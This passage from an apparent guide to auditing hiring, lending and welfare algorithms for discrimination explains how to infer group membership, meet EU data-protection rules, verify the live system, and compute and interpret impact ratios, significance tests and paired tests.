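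Published neighbourhood statistics are a poor substitute. Van Bekkum points out that they describe the general population, which may be quite different from the students who receive grants.

### Inferring group membership from names and addresses

Auditors can also estimate people's group membership from their names and addresses, as Colorado's draft rule for life insurers proposes. They combine the two using *Bayes' rule*, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence.

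Suppose 20 percent of the people in an applicant's neighbourhood belong to group B and the rest to group A. Her surname occurs among 6 in 1,000 members of group B and 1 in 1,000 members of group A. Among 100,000 people in such a neighbourhood, 120 members of group B and 80 members of group A would have this name. The probability that she belongs to group B is therefore 120 out of 200, or 60 percent:

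P(B given name and area) = (0.006 × 0.20) ÷ (0.006 × 0.20 + 0.001 × 0.80) = 0.60

In a neighbourhood where only 5 percent of people belong to group B, the same surname would give a probability of 24 percent. The calculation also assumes that within each group, people with this surname are no more likely than others to live in a particular neighbourhood, which may be false.

Errors in these estimates can hide discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and 500 from group A and 360 from group B pass. The true impact ratio is 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold. If the method labels 80 percent of each group correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to who passes, the estimated ratio is about 0.82, above the threshold.

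| Label | People | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 from A and 200 from B | 400 + 72 = 472 | 47.2 percent |
| Group B | 200 from A and 800 from B | 100 + 288 = 388 | 38.8 percent |

The measured ratio is 0.82, so the tool appears to meet the threshold. The gap in pass rates has shrunk from 14 percentage points to 8.4 because each labelled group contains people from the other.

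Errors can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose half of group B have distinctive names and 26 percent of them pass, while 46 percent of the other half pass, giving the group an overall pass rate of 36 percent. If the method identifies only people with distinctive names as group B and labels everyone else as group A, the measured ratio is 0.53 instead of the true 0.72. The tool may well be penalising distinctive names, but 0.53 is the wrong figure for group B as a whole.

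The auditor therefore needs to measure the method's errors among the deployer's own applicants, for example by asking a random sample of them which group they belong to. In the first example, the auditor could recover the true gap by dividing 8.4 by 0.6, which is the share of group B labelled B minus the share of group A labelled B. This simple correction works only because the groups are equal in size and the errors are unrelated to whether an applicant passes. Van Bekkum similarly notes that, even with methods meant to avoid sensitive data, someone probably still needs real data to check the guesses.

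### Using sensitive data under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bans the use of especially sensitive personal data, including data on ethnic origin, religion, disability and sexual orientation. The ban does not cover sex or age, so an employer can compare the pass rates of women and men without needing an exception.

Explicit consent can lift the ban, but it is often invalid when one side has much more power. For example, a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. The AI Act originally created an exception for bias checks, but only for providers of high-risk systems. Van Bekkum criticised this restriction because discrimination also depends on how deployers use a system.

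The 2026 amendment removed that limit. The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now covers deployers of high-risk systems as well as providers and deployers of "other AI systems and models". A bank that scores loan applicants can rely on it, and so can a city whose permit-scoring tool is not on the high-risk list. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which added the article, gives tools for permits and licences as an example. The article has been in force since July 2026, which lets deployers use it before their main duties under the Act begin.

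This legal basis still does not cover everyone. An agency that ranks claims with a simple hand-written formula may not be using an "AI system" as the Act defines it. Journalists and researchers who audit a system uninvited are neither its provider nor its deployer, so they need another legal basis, such as the consent of people who volunteer their data.

A deployer may use sensitive data only if this is "strictly necessary" to find and correct bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or certain other serious harms. Van Bekkum explains that under EU case law, a strictly necessary measure must have a precise purpose and be the least intrusive one that works. "Comparing how often the agency investigates correct claims from people of Turkish and Dutch origin" is a better purpose than "checking our system for bias", which is probably too vague. A random sample of claimants may be enough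 for this comparison. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies asked in January 2026 for the strict test to remain when lawmakers extended the exception.

The deployer must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The deployer limits reuse of the data, secures it and replaces names with codes where possible.
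- Only authorised people can see the data, and the deployer documents their access.
- No "other parties" receive the data or gain access to it.
- The deployer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Article 4a does not replace the GDPR's other rules, so the deployer also needs an ordinary legal ground for using personal data. Van Bekkum thought that providers could most plausibly cite their legal duty to examine their data for bias, but deployers have no such duty under Article 4a. A public body might instead cite its public tasks, and a company might cite its legitimate interests. A company that relies on legitimate interests has to inform people and let them object, and if many people object, the remaining data may no longer be representative.

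It is unclear from the article whether the ban on access by "other parties" covers external auditors. Until a court or regulator settles this, the cautious approach is for the auditor to write the analysis, watch authorised staff run it on the deployer's computers, and take away only the totals for each group. To check that staff ran the right analysis on the right data, the auditor can add invented records with known results and see whether they change the totals as expected. Because the deployer must later delete the sensitive data, the auditor should keep the code and anonymous totals for comparison with the next audit.

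### Checking that the evidence comes from the live system

An auditor has to verify that the data come from the system that makes the decisions, because people can supply data from a different one, by mistake or on purpose. Cen and Alur write that query results match how an AI system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the auditor queries the same version the deployer uses, with the same settings.

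The auditor, not the deployer, should choose which cases to examine. If the deployer is an employer whose website gives every applicant a receipt number, the auditor can get the full list of numbers from the company that hosts the site. When the site has issued 2,000 receipts but the evidence file contains only 1,940 applications, for example, the employer has to account for the other 60. The auditor also picks 100 receipt numbers at random and asks for those files the same day, which leaves the employer little time to alter them.

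*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes 13 months of fairness audits of language models, using 248,400 queries. In that time, providers retired two of the models, removed a third and changed a fourth without changing its name. The bias persisted in their successors in different forms, but the evidence about the original models was out of date. The paper concludes that an audit needs a date, a record of which model answered, and a rule for when to repeat the audit.

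Identifying a system takes more than a product name. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) recommends recording the exact model revision, the software and hardware that ran it, and a *fingerprint* of the model. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The auditor can compare the fingerprint of the test copy with that of the live system. Under the paper's protocol, a change to the software setup reopens the audit.

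Some changes are harmless, however. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on AI coding services, found that existing checks on which model a service runs either wrongly flagged honest providers after authorised changes or missed modified versions of the claimed model. It proposes listing the authorised setups in advance and testing whether any of them explains the results. An auditor of a hiring tool could likewise get a list of approved versions and settings before testing.

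**Replaying logged cases.** The auditor runs a sample of past applications through the tool again and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If the log records a score of 76 and the tool now gives 84, someone may have changed the software, the settings or the log. Small differences can occur even when nobody has changed anything. In *Same Model, Different People*, a repeat run of the same model changed one measured gap between women and men from 0.0516 to 0.0518, and the verdict stayed the same. The auditor should decide beforehand how much variation to accept, and look most closely at applicants whose scores cross the cut-off. Replaying requires the old version of the tool, which the provider may no longer have.

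### Securing the provider's cooperation by contract

Much of this depends on the provider, and the law gives deployers only limited help. From January 2027, providers in Colorado must tell deployers about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and notify them of important updates. They don't have to let an auditor test the system. The EU's 2026 amendments require some technical access between companies that build or modify high-risk systems, but this duty does not extend to ordinary deployers.

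A deployer should therefore put the provider's cooperation in the contract before it buys the system, while it can still choose another product. The following terms would cover most of what an auditor needs:

- The auditor may query every version the deployer uses, with the deployer's own settings.
- The provider announces updates in advance and keeps each old version available for testing for an agreed period, such as three years.
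- The deployer can export all scores, inputs and logs in a usable format, even after the contract ends.
- The provider shares its full test reports, including whose data it used and which cut-offs it tested.
- An engineer who knows the system answers the auditor's questions within a fixed number of days.
- Confidentiality rules protect the provider's code but do not stop the auditor from publishing results or giving evidence to a regulator.
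- The provider cannot veto the choice of auditor, and the deployer may withhold payment or cancel if the provider refuses to cooperate.

A small employer may not be able to get all of this from a large software provider. It could join with other customers to ask for the same terms, or at least insist on query access and exportable records. If the provider still refuses, the auditor should list the criteria that nobody could test and say why. Whether the missing evidence counts against the deployer in court is a separate legal question.

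## Measuring differences in outcomes between groups

An auditor who has complete records and knows each applicant's group starts by counting how many people in each group applied and how many got the favourable outcome. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to decide whom to count and to estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### Rates and ratios

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 300 of the men and 192 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent for men and 24 percent for women. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives the impact ratio:

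Women's impact ratio = 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80

A ratio of exactly 0.80 does not break the four-fifths rule, but if one fewer woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.796, which generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule allows exceptions in both directions (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant. Employers may measure adverse impact in another way, but they should have a justification available, according to a later part of the guidelines (EEOC, 2016).

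Federal bodies other than the EEOC are also turning against these guidelines. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they reflect an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The federal personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its own regulations. New York City's audits do not depend on the guidelines because the city's rules contain their own definition of the impact ratio. Auditors elsewhere can still treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as a rough warning sign.

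When nearly everyone passes, the impact ratio can be close to 1 even if one group fails much more often than the other. If 99 percent of men and 96 percent of women pass, the ratio is 0.97, but women are four times as likely to fail. The auditor should therefore report each group's pass rate as well as the ratio.

For tools that produce scores, New York City uses the *scoring rate*, the share of a group that scores above the median. This measure can understate the gap between groups at the cut-off an employer uses. In the earlier example, if men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width that fit the pass rates at cut-offs of 50 and 80, about 56 percent of men and 44 percent of women score above the median. The published ratio would be about 0.79, compared with 0.57 at the employer's real cut-off. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a study of the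 city's published audits, recommends measuring the gap across the full range of scores, in ways that reflect how employers use them.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

To judge whether the gap in the first example could be a coincidence, the auditor asks how often a gap this large would appear if the tool passed men and women at the same underlying rate. Overall, 492 of the 1,800 applicants passed, or 27.3 percent. The *standard error*, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is:

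√[0.273 × 0.727 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)] = 0.0211

The actual gap is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06. Dividing it by the standard error gives a figure called *z*:

z = 0.06 ÷ 0.0211 ≈ 2.8

By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below -1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5 percent of the time. Chance would produce a z of 2.8 or more in either direction about once in 200 times.

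The auditor can also calculate a *95 percent confidence interval*, a range of underlying ratios that are reasonably compatible with the data. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(0.80) ± 1.96 × √(1/192 − 1/800 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) = −0.223 ± 0.155

Converting the two ends back into ratios gives about 0.68 to 0.93. The interval excludes 1, the ratio for equal pass rates, but the underlying ratio could be above or below 0.80.

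Now take a smaller employer, whose tool passes 15 of 50 men and 9 of 40 women. The rates are 30 and 22.5 percent, so the ratio is 0.75 and breaks the four-fifths rule. Overall, 24 of 90 applicants passed, or 26.7 percent. The same calculations give:

z = 0.075 ÷ √[0.267 × 0.733 × (1/50 + 1/40)] = 0.075 ÷ 0.0938 ≈ 0.8

ln(0.75) ± 1.96 × √(1/9 − 1/40 + 1/15 − 1/50) = −0.288 ± 0.714

The interval for the ratio is about 0.37 to 1.53.

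| | Larger employer | Smaller employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 300 of 1,000 (30 percent) | 15 of 50 (30 percent) |
| Women who passed | 192 of 800 (24 percent) | 9 of 40 (22.5 percent) |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Below four-fifths? | No | Yes |
| z | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 95 percent interval for the ratio | 0.68 to 0.93 | 0.37 to 1.53 |

The larger employer satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the evidence of a real gap is much stronger there. The ratio measures the size of the gap, while z measures how surprising a gap of that size would be by chance alone.

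The smaller employer's result does not show that its tool passes men and women at equal rates. If the tool really passed women at three-quarters of the men's rate, a sample this small would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between pass rates of 30 and 24 percent, an auditor would need roughly 850 applicants of each sex.

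*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule often flags fair procedures and misses unfair ones. For example, if the smaller employer's tool passed both sexes at an underlying rate of 30 percent, one sex's observed rate would still fall below 80 percent of the other's more than 40 percent of the time. If the women's underlying rate were 75 percent of the men's, their observed rate would reach 80 percent of the men's about as often.

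Large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a small gap can be statistically significant. In Bew v. City of Chicago (1997), Black police trainees passed a state exam at about 98 percent of the white trainees' rate. So many people took the exam that the gap was about five standard errors. The city asked the judge to dismiss the claim because the pass rates satisfied the four-fifths rule, but the judge ordered a full trial.

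A statistical test is useful even when a deployer's records include every applicant. The deployer might object that these records are not a sample, but the auditor wants to know how the selection process works, and last year's applicants are only one set of people it could have dealt with. The test shows whether the gap is likely to be more than an accident of who applied that year, though not what caused it.

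### Applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown

Suppose 200 more people applied to the larger employer without stating their sex. New York City's rules leave them out of the ratio and require the auditor only to report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such people could change the result. They first assume that all 200 are women who failed, then that all 200 are women who passed:

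Lowest rate for women = 192 ÷ (800 + 200) = 0.192

Highest rate for women = (192 + 200) ÷ (800 + 200) = 0.392

Dividing the lower and upper bounds on the women's rate by the men's rate of 0.30 gives a ratio between 0.64 and 1.31. The published ratio of 0.80 is therefore compatible with either a large disadvantage or a large advantage for women.

These bounds assume that everyone of unknown sex belongs to one group and that the other group's rate stays the same. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the first assumption is unlikely. They also tried a milder one, in which the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes as the known ones. About 89 of the 200 would then be women, and the ratio would lie between 0.72 and 1.05.

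The second assumption can make the bounds too narrow. If all 200 were men who passed, the men's rate would rise to 500 out of 1,200, or 41.7 percent, and the women's ratio would fall to 0.58.

An auditor can often narrow the range because the employer knows which applicants passed, even if it doesn't know their sex. If 50 of the 200 passed, the ratio must lie between 0.61 and 1.09, however the auditor divides them between women and men. Gerchick and colleagues recommend calculating the selection rate of people with unknown characteristics for this reason. The range is still wide, so it may be worth asking these applicants again, or estimating their group from names and addresses if the law allows it and the auditor can measure the errors.

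Missing data and chance are separate sources of uncertainty. The confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.93 is calculated as if the auditor knew every applicant's sex. Collecting thousands more applications would not remove the uncertainty from missing data if the applicant's sex were still missing from the same share of them.

### What New York City's audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every bias audit published under New York City's law from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and copying out tables. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and, if the report specified it, one type of position. Two of the researchers work for the ACLU, which has criticised the law, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

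| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 | 53 percent of audits |
| At least one impact ratio was above 1 | 54 percent of audits |
| Some applicants' race or sex was missing | 83 percent of audits |
| The ratio could be below 0.8 if all missing applicants belonged to that group | 70 percent of ratios with the necessary data |
| The ratio could be below 0.8 if missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others | 28 percent of ratios with the necessary data |
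| The report did not give the date when the employer began using the tool | 86 percent of audits |

One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some for very small groups, and a single ratio below 0.8 puts it in the 53 percent, so that figure does not mean that half the tools discriminate. An earlier study of 13 reports, which Gerchick and colleagues cite, found that 96 percent of 386 individual ratios were above 0.8. In the larger collection, all the ratios below 0.8 involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex.

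The 70 percent figure rests on the extreme assumption about missing applicants, so it shows that most of these published ratios cannot rule out a breach of the four-fifths rule, but not that a breach is likely. Even so, several audits had more applicants with unknown characteristics than with known ones, and their ratios are of little use to a reader.

Some audits did not measure real decisions. About 75 percent of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the researchers could not identify the source for the rest. One audit filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, which would probably give ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample, however the tool treats real applicants. Another used test data that produced the same selection rate for every group.

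When auditors pooled real data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to contain the same results for HireVue's tools.

Pooling data across employers can hide a serious gap at one of them. Suppose a large employer passes 2,500 of 5,000 men and 2,375 of 5,000 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.95. A smaller employer using the same tool passes 100 of 250 men and 50 of 250 women, a ratio of 0.50. The pooled ratio is 0.93, which the smaller employer could publish instead of its own.

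The researchers also found that in some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. HackerRank's tools for plagiarism detection and image analysis raised a different problem. Candidates would prefer not to be selected by these tools, so an auditor who treats selection as a favorable outcome will report a group's disadvantage as an advantage.

Some reports nevertheless gave reassuring verdicts. One dashboard marked every result green although it relied entirely on test data. BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit framework, declared that a tool had passed its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published BABL audit with a failing result, possibly because clients who fail do not publish their audits.

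### Whom to compare, and over what period

Suppose three groups apply for a job. Group A has 500 applicants and a selection rate of 30 percent, group B has 450 and a rate of 24 percent, and group C has 15 and a rate of 40 percent. If the auditor divides each group's rate by that of C, the group with the highest rate, the ratio is 0.75 for A and 0.60 for B. But C's rate is based on just six selected applicants. If the auditor divides by A's rate instead, B's ratio rises to 0.80 and C's becomes 1.33.

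Some audits report ratios above 1, which should be impossible under New York City's definition. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose auditor apparently chose the comparison group only from groups with more than 2 percent of the applicants. Most of the other cases came from DCI Consulting Group, an audit firm whose method of combining data sometimes produced a comparison group that was not the most selected group.

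Using a larger group for comparison is often statistically sensible, but the auditor should choose it before seeing the results, explain the choice, and also show the ratio that the law prescribes. Comparing B with A and C combined would instead show whether members of B do worse than everyone else.

The auditor also has to decide who counts as an applicant. If another 200 women started the larger employer's application but gave up at a video interview, they might not appear in its records. Including them would reduce the women's rate from 24 to 19.2 percent. If no men gave up, the ratio would fall to 0.64. Under the EEOC's guidelines, a smaller gap may count as adverse impact if the employer's actions disproportionately discouraged one group from applying. The guidelines also caution that special recruitment can attract an unusual set of applicants, which makes the rates harder to interpret.

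A longer time window gives the auditor more data but can combine periods with different rules. Suppose 600 men and 200 women apply in the first half of the year, and 50 percent of each group pass. The employer then raises the cut-off. In the second half, 200 men and 600 women apply, and 10 percent of each group pass. Over the full year, 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women pass, although the two groups had equal pass rates in each half.

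| Period | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 300 of 600 (50 percent) | 100 of 200 (50 percent) | 1.00 |
| July to December | 20 of 200 (10 percent) | 60 of 600 (10 percent) | 1.00 |
| Whole year | 320 of 800 (40 percent) | 160 of 800 (20 percent) | 0.50 |

The yearly gap arises because most of the women applied when the cut-off was higher, an example of Simpson's paradox. Mitratech, a software company, advises employers to check whether a group does consistently worse across periods before combining the data. They can then use a method such as the Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the groups within each period and combines the results. In this example, the test would show no gap. The auditor should still ask why the employer raised the cut-off just as more women began to apply.

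If the numbers are too small to be reliable, the EEOC's guidelines allow evidence from a longer period, or from similar circumstances elsewhere if the selection procedure was used in the same manner. Courts may not accept such combined data. In the Lopez ruling, described by DCI Consulting (2014), the judge disregarded several breaches of the four-fifths rule because the samples were too small. Combining the data might have led to a different result, but the judge refused to combine data across municipalities, because their applicants might not be similar, or across years, because the same people might appear twice.

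New York City's annual audit deadline does not guarantee recent data. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 reports from 2023 with their 2024 successors and found that some of the newer reports appeared to cover the same period as the older ones. An auditor should normally use data from when the system's current version and cut-off came into use, and report earlier periods separately.

### Small groups, combined groups and many tests

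Overall results for women and for an ethnic group can hide a problem for women in that group. In an extreme case, a tool passes 40 percent of white men and Black women but only 20 percent of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the overall pass rate is 30 percent for women, men, white applicants and Black applicants. Comparing pass rates by sex or race alone then gives a ratio of 1.00, even though Black men and white women pass at half the rate of the other two groups, a ratio of 0.50.

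Checking combined groups reveals such patterns, but leaves fewer people in each group. In New York City's "culture fit" example, the highest scoring rate is 75 percent, for both the group of 16 Hispanic men and the group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. The ratios for the other combined groups depend on that rate. If one more of the four men had scored below the median, their group's rate would have dropped to 50 percent.

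The city lets auditors leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided they explain why and still report its size and rate. A group's share of the data is a poor guide to how reliable its ratio is. The four men in the example are 2.4 percent of the 168 people, so the auditor must include them. But in an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could exclude a group of 1,900, even though that is large enough for a good estimate.

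A better rule would depend on a group's size and how precisely the auditor can estimate its rate. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes conventional tests for large groups and Bayesian methods for small ones. The Bayesian methods combine the data with an explicit starting assumption about which rates are plausible. The approach also identifies the smallest gap that the data could reveal for each group. The auditor can then report, for instance, that the records for 12 Asian women could reveal only a very large disadvantage, which is more informative than reporting "no significant difference".

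Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. New York City's rules use two sex categories, seven racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations of the two. Comparing one group in each set with all the others in that set takes 20 tests. If the tool treated everyone alike and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The real tests overlap, so this figure is only a guide.

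A simple remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result is significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.25 percent of the time. The larger employer's gap between women and men, which chance would produce about 0.45 percent of the time, would no longer be significant. An audit could therefore miss a real gap because it also tested many other groups.

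It seems better for auditors to name a few main comparisons in advance, based on complaints or the known history of the occupation, and treat the rest as leads to check with new data. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, lists "How Many Tests Have Been Done?" among the questions to consider. In answering, an auditor should include every time window and definition they tried. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "discrimination-hacking", which means choosing data or models that make the figures look better.

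New York City's categories come from the EEO-1, a federal form on which large employers report their workers' race and sex. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1, and in December it voted 2–1 to do so, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The city's auditors should state which version of the categories they use, so that later audits remain comparable.

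### Taking qualifications into account

Different selection rates may reflect differences in qualifications. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to be electricians, and 600 of the men and 300 of the women have a licence. The tool passes half of the licensed applicants and a tenth of the others, regardless of sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed applicants who passed | 300 of 600 | 150 of 300 |
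| Unlicensed applicants who passed | 40 of 400 | 70 of 700 |
| Selection rate | 34 percent | 22 percent |

The women's impact ratio is 0.65, but women pass as often as men among both licensed and unlicensed applicants. Comparing people who are alike in some respect is called *controlling* for it. Here, controlling for the licence shows that it accounts for the whole gap. The auditor still has to find out whether the job requires a licence and whether the tool gives it too much weight.

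The same numbers could instead describe an internal promotion, with a "high potential" rating from the applicants' current managers in place of the licence. If the men and women did equally good work but managers gave the rating to 600 men and 300 women, the discrimination happened before the tool processed the applications. Controlling for the rating would make the measured gap disappear while women continued to lose promotions. A control can hide discrimination whenever it is itself a result of biased treatment, and an auditor cannot tell from the figures alone whether it is.

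Before using a control, the auditor should ask who assigned it, what it measures and whether independent evidence shows that it matters for the job. The auditor should be more suspicious of past salary and managers' ratings than of a driving licence for a driving job. A tool's own score should never be a control in an audit of that tool, because comparing women and men with the same score removes the difference the auditor is looking for.

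Leaving out a valid control can also hide a problem. If women and men pass at the same rate but the women are better qualified, women may be passing less often than equally qualified men. The auditor should show the gap before and after adding each important control, so readers can see which factors change it. Any gap that remains may still be due to a legitimate factor that nobody recorded.

Ferrara writes that a model may favour a group because of one feature and penalise it because of another, so that the effects cancel out. Outcomes would then look equal even though the model treats members of the groups differently. Detecting this requires testing the tool itself.

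### Error rates among qualified people

An impact ratio includes all applicants, qualified or not. In the next example, 50 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women who apply are qualified.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants who passed | 36 of 50 (72 percent) | 20 of 50 (40 percent) |
| Unqualified applicants who passed | 4 of 50 (8 percent) | 20 of 50 (40 percent) |
| Selection rate | 40 percent | 40 percent |

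The impact ratio is 1.00, but the tool rejects 60 percent of qualified women and 28 percent of qualified men. It identifies qualified men fairly well but selects among women as if at random. For a qualified woman, the rejection rate among qualified people matters more than the overall selection rate.

The same reasoning supports the welfare agency's criterion about people with correct claims, who suffer most from a needless suspension of payments. An overall investigation rate would also include people whose claims contain errors.

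Equal error rates and equal selection rates can conflict. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to a bank for loans. In group A, 600 would repay, and in group B, 400 would. In both groups, the bank's system approves 80 percent of those who would repay and 10 percent of those who would not. The error rates are therefore equal, but the system approves 52 percent of applicants in group A and 38 percent in group B.

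| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and would repay | 480 of 600 | 320 of 400 |
| Approved and would not repay | 40 of 400 | 60 of 600 |
| Selection rate | 52 percent | 38 percent |
| Share of approved borrowers who would repay | 92 percent | 84 percent |

The two groups have identical error rates, but group B's impact ratio is 0.73, below the four-fifths threshold. A third measure, the share of approved borrowers who repay, is lower for group B.

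A short formula shows why this happens. If *p* is the share of a group who would repay, *t* is the approval rate among them and *f* is the approval rate among the rest, then:

Selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the difference in selection rates is:

(0.6 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points

The difference disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if *t* equals *f*, which means the system cannot distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. To give group B the same selection rate as group A, the bank would have to approve 520 people in group B. Only 400 people in group B would repay, so at least 120 of those approved would not.

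Nobody can calculate which of these measures should take priority. The auditor and the deployer, or a regulator, should decide before the results are known, considering whom each kind of mistake harms. In fraud investigations, error rates among innocent people seem the natural choice. For hiring, selection rates are usually a better starting point, because employers rarely have reliable records of which rejected applicants were qualified. Either way, the report should include the other measures so that readers can see how they conflict.

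The main practical weakness of error rates is that auditors lack reliable data on outcomes to calculate them. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees only the work of the people it hires. Even these records may be biased, for example if a manager underrates women or if one group is charged higher interest, which makes it harder to repay. For hiring, the auditor can ask independent experts to assess a random sample of applications without seeing names or scores. A bank can approve a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see how many repay, though it must accept some losses.

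## Testing the tool and the people who use it

At a cut-off of 80, the employer in the example passed 100 of 1,000 men and 57 of 1,000 women. The auditor cannot tell from these figures which step caused the gap. The tool may lower scores for something that more women than men have on their forms, or the women who applied last year may have had less of the experience the job needs. The auditor also cannot tell from past outcomes how the tool would score people unlike last year's applicants. To find out, the auditor has to change something deliberately and see whether the result changes.

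### The paired test

A paired test applies the method of the old résumé experiments to software. For the employer's tool, it would work like this:

1. The auditor collects or writes realistic applications for the employer's jobs. Many should score close to the cut-off, where a small change in score can change the outcome.
2. The auditor makes two copies of each application that differ in only one signal, such as a man's or a woman's first name.
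3. The auditor uses many different names, so that the result does not depend on one unusual name.
4. The auditor submits each copy separately, in random order, to the version and settings the employer uses.
5. The auditor submits some copies twice without changing them, to learn how much the scores vary by themselves.
6. The auditor compares the two results within each pair.

Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 pairs.

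| | Woman's copy passed | Woman's copy failed |
|---|---|---|
| Man's copy passed | 300 | 40 |
| Man's copy failed | 20 | 640 |

The tool passed 340 men's copies and 320 women's copies. In 940 pairs the name made no difference, so the evidence is in the other 60. If the tool had no preference, those 60 should split roughly evenly, but they split 40 to 20. *McNemar's test* measures how surprising this is:

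(|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 361 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.0

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. An auditor who ignored the pairing and compared 340 out of 1,000 with 320 out of 1,000 would get a z of about 0.95 and conclude that the gap could easily be chance. Pairing works better because both copies of an application are equally strong, so differences in quality between applications cannot obscure the effect of the name.

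The impact ratio in this test is 0.94, well above four-fifths. That doesn't help the employer much, because the test is evidence of direct discrimination, and the four-fifths rule applies to procedures that look neutral.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to widen as an auditor compares more versions of an application, even when the scores vary only by chance. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested six versions, using names to signal different combinations of race and sex. In an early draft, they compared the gap across the six scores with the difference between two runs of the same application. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as substantial bias. They later proved that chance alone would make it about 2.25 times as large on average. An auditor testing six versions should therefore compare the gap across them with the gap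 across six repeat runs of the same application.

A test may find no bias only because it is too weak to detect any. To check, the auditor can add a known bias to a copy of the results, for example by taking two points off every woman's score, and see whether the analysis finds it.

### What a name cannot signal

A tool that gives lower scores to applicants with typically Black names may be reacting to race, or to what the names suggest about income and education. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". Morla and colleagues found that the impressions names give of social status closely followed the impressions they give of race. An auditor can partly separate the two by including names from the same ethnic group that suggest different social backgrounds. A second signal, such as membership of a cultural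 association, also helps. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that the choice of signal can change the conclusion about a model.

A tool can still discriminate after names are deleted from résumés. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites Amazon's experimental recruiting tool, which learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that language models reading anonymised résumés showed demographic bias caused by subtle social and cultural markers.

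Age is harder to signal than sex because older applicants usually have more experience. A 60-year-old with five years of work history looks odd, and one with 35 years no longer matches a 30-year-old applicant on experience.

Disability is harder still to test for. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered its ranking by GPT-4. The result is striking because an award should help an applicant, but it also shows the difficulty of such tests, since the two résumés no longer contain the same achievements. Many disabled applicants never mention a disability, and the obstacle may be a video interview or a timed form, which a résumé test does not cover. Asking disabled testers to complete the whole application is probably more useful. Leaving disability out would be a serious omission,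 because a review of hiring experiments cited in the same paper found discrimination against disabled and older applicants at least as severe as ethnic discrimination.

A paired test of names can also miss indirect discrimination. Suppose the tool takes six points off for a career break, and 30 percent of the women who apply have had one, compared with 10 percent of the men. The two applications in a pair differ only in name, so either both lose the six points or neither does. To detect the penalty, the auditor would need to add a career break to some applications, keep the names the same, and see whether the scores fall. The auditor could then use the employer's records to count how many women and men the rule affects.

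### Paired tests of language models

Many hiring tools now use large language models, and researchers have run paired tests on the models themselves. Their results conflict.

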